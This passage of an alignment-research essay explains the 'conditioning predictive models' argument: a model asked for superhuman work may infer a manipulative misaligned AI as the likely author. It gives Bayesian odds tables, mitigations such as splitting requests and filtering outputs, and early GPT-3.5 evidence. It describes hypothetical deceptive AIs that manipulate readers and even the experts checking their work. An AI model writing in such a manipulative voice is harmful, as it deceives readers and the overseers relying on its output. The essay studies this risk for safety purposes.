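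A text's author may be the hidden reason it scores highly. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a future language model that predicts text by inferring what in the world would have produced it. They compare the collection of training data to a camera, and a prompt to a recording from which the model infers what lies outside the frame. For example, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have pointed to brilliant human players in 1990, but almost certainly to a computer by 2022.

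They worry about requests for work far better than people are likely to produce, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. Their argument needs four premises:

- The model predicts a text by inferring its likely causes.
- It gives some probability to the existence of a capable misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with people's, that would write such a text to manipulate its readers.
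- People are so unlikely to write the requested text that this AI becomes the likelier author.
- An imitation of the AI's writing would be dangerous even if the model doing the imitating were much less capable.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) puts numbers on the third premise. It assumes that a manipulative AI would anticipate any request and ensure that a matching text existed. If the model gives such an AI a prior probability of one in a million, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

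| Probability that people would produce the text | Probability that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

The probability of the AI explanation stays fixed while that of the human explanation falls, just as the probability of an exploit stays fixed while that of honest work falls as tasks get longer. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would always produce a matching text. If it did so only once in 10,000 cases, the two explanations would be equally likely when the human probability reached one in ten billion instead of one in a million.

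The argument applies even if the predictive model has no aims of its own. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) stresses that conditioning favors likely outcomes rather than extreme ones, so a request for a large number of paperclips leads to a story about someone buying them in a shop. The danger comes from requests that have no likely enough ordinary story.

Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, gives an example in which success could also come from luck. A prompt introduces Alice as the world's best researcher on AI safety, and the resulting text does well on a test of research ability. Alice might be a capable and honest researcher, a deceptive AI, or an overconfident person who got lucky. Adding 132 correct mathematical proofs to the prompt makes the lucky person less likely. Adding a statement that experts have checked her solutions to unsolved problems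 is riskier, because a deceptive AI could have manipulated the experts. Jermyn therefore suggests asking the model to write out the proofs, then checking them in the real world.

### Keeping the request ordinary

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to make a model more likely to predict a human author. A prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has halted the production of computer chips, so that nobody could build a powerful AI later. But the model may assign some probability to such an AI already existing, and describing future events can't reduce that probability to zero. Training only on older text would lower it, but would leave out useful data. Removing AI-written text from the training data might train the model never to predict an AI author, although an AI could still influence what people write.

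Dividing the work is more promising. Suppose the prior for a manipulative AI is again one in a million, and a solution has two independent parts, each of which people would produce with probability one in 1,000. Requesting the whole solution at once carries a 50% risk of an AI author, while requesting the parts separately carries a risk of about 0.1% for each request. However, the developer can't simply paste the first answer into the second prompt, because so much good research appearing suddenly would itself be suspicious. And if the risk is independent for each request, the small risks from many requests can add up to a large one.

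Their simplest suggestion is to ask for less. A developer could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without benefit. They think careful conditioning could perhaps extract work as good as the best that people might do, but not work beyond that.

### Do models infer hidden authors?

There is little evidence that models reason this way. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote a general essay that began by denying that any single solution exists. When they presented the title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. In both cases the likeliest author was apparently an ordinary person writing an ordinary document. In another sample, the model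 ended an essay about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues found this worrying, but the model gave a different author when they asked for one at the start of the essay, and its fine-tuning may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

Their best guess was that models of that time mostly modeled unusual versions of the present instead of predicting the future. Those models are now old, and it is uncertain whether the theory fits newer models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. An AI author also isn't necessarily manipulative. As AI writes more of the text on the internet, a model may well attribute excellent work to an AI that was doing what someone asked.

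One commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that a model would simulate a world, and pointed out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Jermyn had proposed a prompt in which humanity bans AI research in the year 2000 and studies safety for 2,000 years. Another commenter thought the likeliest explanation of such a strange history was an AI that had staged it. Someone asked in reply why this should be likelier than people having behaved unusually. The commenter's argument depends on which explanation is likelier, and nobody has measured the probabilities.

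An extraordinary document may also be fiction, a joke or an exaggeration. If its title claims a complete solution, the author is much more likely to be someone who is wrong than a superhuman AI. A prompt conditions on the document's claims about itself, and false claims are easy to write.

### Real successes and imagined ones

Every output that passes a filter reached the reward threshold, whether through good work, an exploit or luck. Prompting a model with a description of a success doesn't guarantee this, because the model will usually write something even if it can't do the task. A filter returns nothing if no output reaches the threshold.

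Filtering doesn't completely remove the problem of hidden authors. If the base model sometimes writes in the manner of a manipulative AI, and such outputs score well, a filter raises their share. But the 1/q limit still applies, so if the model writes this way once in a billion outputs, these outputs could make up most of what the filter keeps only if the developer drew roughly a billion samples for each one kept. A prompt can describe an event that rare in one sentence, with very little compute.

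A developer can combine prompting with filtering by writing a prompt that ordinary authors could plausibly satisfy, sampling many outputs, and keeping those that pass tests. The prompt makes good work more common without requiring a strange explanation for it, and the tests check the work itself. Some outputs may still pass by exploiting the tests.
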